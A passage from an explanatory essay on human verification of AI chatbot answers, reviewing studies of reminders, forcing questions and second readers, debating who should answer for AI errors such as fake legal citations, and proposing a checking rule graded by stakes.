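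Chen and Gero added an answer-first step to an ordinary chatbot, so that users had to draft a tentative response before it replied. They tested this step and five other obstacles on 24 people writing paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. With the answer-first step, people felt more ownership of the result than with a normal chatbot, and they found it less frustrating than any of the other obstacles. However, it did not help them remember what they had written, and with each of the six obstacles people took longer on average than when they wrote without AI. The study did not measure accuracy, but it suggests that an answer-first rule can use up all the time AI was supposed to save on a paragraph this short.

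### Reminders, questions and second readers

The closest test of an instruction like OpenAI's comes from Bo and colleagues. Some of their participants saw a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information" added to every answer. This significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice on the law school questions, which no other design they tried did. It had no such effect on the bean task, and it did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task. Each participant saw the sentence only four times, whereas a regular chatbot user sees such a message thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

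Another of their designs gave people the AI's reasoning but left them to work out the answer. This helped them stick to their own answer when the advice was wrong, but they took significantly longer, and on the bean task it also made them miss some good advice.

An employer could instead make staff answer questions about an AI draft before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, three of which had errors in the AI's plan and draft. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to predict what would happen if a step changed, and a third group did both. People who looked for assumptions over-relied least and those who predicted the effects of changes over-relied most, but neither group differed significantly from people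 who faced no questions. In the analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants nevertheless thought the questions about changes were more helpful.

Nobody seems to have run a trial of Opinion 512, court certificates, the New South Wales ban or the Associated Press's rule. Researchers could compare filings before judges who require a certificate with filings before those who do not, but they would have to check the citations in both sets themselves. Counts of published cases of fake citations would mislead them, since a judge who requires certificates may also look harder for fakes.

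No one seems to have tested a second reader for chatbot answers either, but one of the legal cases shows how a second reader can fail. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute a boy without noticing that the reasons for it cited a nonexistent case. Suppose one careful reader catches 60 per cent of errors. Two such readers working separately would together miss only 16 per cent. But if each relies on the other and catches 35 per cent, together they would miss 42 per cent, slightly more than the 40 per cent that one careful reader would miss alone. The word "separately" in Article 14 is therefore essential. An office could apply it by giving the second reader the claims and the sources but not the first reader's verdict.

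### Who should answer for a mistake?

Many courts hold that whoever uses the output should answer for it. In 2023, the federal appeals court that later decided *Fletcher v. Experian* proposed a certificate like Judge Starr's for all lawyers appearing before it, but it dropped the idea in 2024. The court reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings and that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

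There are good reasons for this position. Only the user knows what an answer is for. A chatbot maker can't tell whether a question about labetalol comes from a student revising for an exam or a nurse beside a patient. The user also chooses to rely on the answer. A professional charges for her judgement, and the person she serves often can't check anything himself, as Farris could not. Liability may change behaviour too. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, people relied on the AI less when money was at stake, though most of the problem remained.

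Critics reply that a duty to check everything is unworkable. Google's Overviews contain about 13 claims each. Someone who sees 24 a month would have 312 claims to check, which would take more than five hours at a minute each. She would soon give up or only pretend to check. Chen and Gero saw this on a small scale when one of their obstacles required users to write at least 20 words before the chatbot would respond. One participant padded his requests with strings of repeated letters. A lawyer with 30 citations to read can just as easily sign a certificate without reading them.

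*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a system becomes harder to supervise as it improves, because accuracy creates trust and people who trust a machine are less likely to notice its failures. That is probably true, but a better system also makes fewer mistakes, so fewer may get through even if people catch a smaller share of them. The objection is strongest where a single missed error would be disastrous.

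Defenders of users' responsibility can also reply that being responsible for a mistake is different from having to check every claim. A driver is liable for an accident even though nobody expects her to inspect the brakes before each journey. Under Opinion 512, too, the amount of checking varies with the task, except when the work goes to a court. This reply works for professionals, who can refuse a task or charge for the time spent checking. It is weaker for a junior employee whose manager chose the tool and set the deadline. In that case, the manager should take some of the responsibility.

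Critics also complain that such duties move the burden from the company that makes a tool to its users. OpenAI does this openly in its terms, and Google has argued that people can verify the sources of its Overviews. The complaint is justified for some faults. Perplexity could have automatically compared the Birmingham quotation with the BBC article before displaying it. If a million readers each spent 20 seconds searching for a quotation instead, they would spend more than 5,500 hours in total. But no company can check whether an answer that is correct for England applies to a tenant who lives in Glasgow and never mentioned it.

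It would therefore be sensible to assign each check to whoever can find the error most easily. Makers should test whether links work and quotations appear on the cited page. Employers should provide the time and access that checking requires, and users should check whether an answer fits their situation and is good enough for their purpose. Some errors are hard for anyone to find, such as a summary that claims slightly more than a long scientific paper does. For those, the sensible rule depends on what would happen if the summary were wrong.

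### A rule graded by stakes

Article 14 already requires oversight in proportion to the risk, and the cost of checking points the same way. An organisation could turn the principle into a rule like this one:

| Use of the answer | What to open | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a restaurant for dinner | Nothing, or the restaurant's own site before a long journey | Opening hours and address |
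| Putting a figure in a report | The cited page, and the original data if that page took the figure from elsewhere | The figure itself, with its date, unit, place and definition |
| Giving a drug dose | The current official product information or the hospital's formulary, whatever the AI cites | The whole dosing entry for this drug, condition and patient, including maximum doses and warnings |

Suppose a chatbot recommends an Italian restaurant near the station. If the food is dull, the diner has wasted an evening, so checking three review sites isn't worth the time. But if she has a serious peanut allergy, she should check a claim that the kitchen uses no nuts as carefully as she would check a drug dose, by reading the restaurant's allergen information and speaking to the staff.

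Suppose a council officer asks for the local unemployment rate, and the chatbot answers 6.2 per cent with a link to a news article. The article may contain that figure but give it as the rate for the whole region, for people under 25, or for the previous year. The officer should follow the article to the official statistics, read the table's heading as well as the number, and cite the statistics in his report. This might take five minutes. If the figure isn't there, he should leave it out, even if it seems plausible.

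In the screenshot experiment, the wrong answer to the labetalol question gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. A nurse who looks up the drug in the formulary will see the error at once if she reads the line for starting doses. But the same entry may also give higher doses for patients who have taken the drug for some time, and a hurried reader could mistake one of those for confirmation of the 500 mg. She also needs to read the lines on age, other illnesses and other medicines, because the usual starting dose may be wrong for her patient. A second person should then work out the dose from the formulary without seeing the first result. If the two disagree, neither should give the drug until they have found out why.

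Nobody appears to have tested a rule that grades AI answers by how much checking they need. Its weak point is that somebody has to assign the grade, and people in a hurry have a reason to choose the one that requires the least checking. A list of named tasks leaves less room for this than an instruction to check whatever is "important". An organisation would also need to regrade an answer when someone reuses it. For example, an unemployment figure that an officer looked up for a chat with a colleague may need no checking until the colleague pastes it into a funding application.
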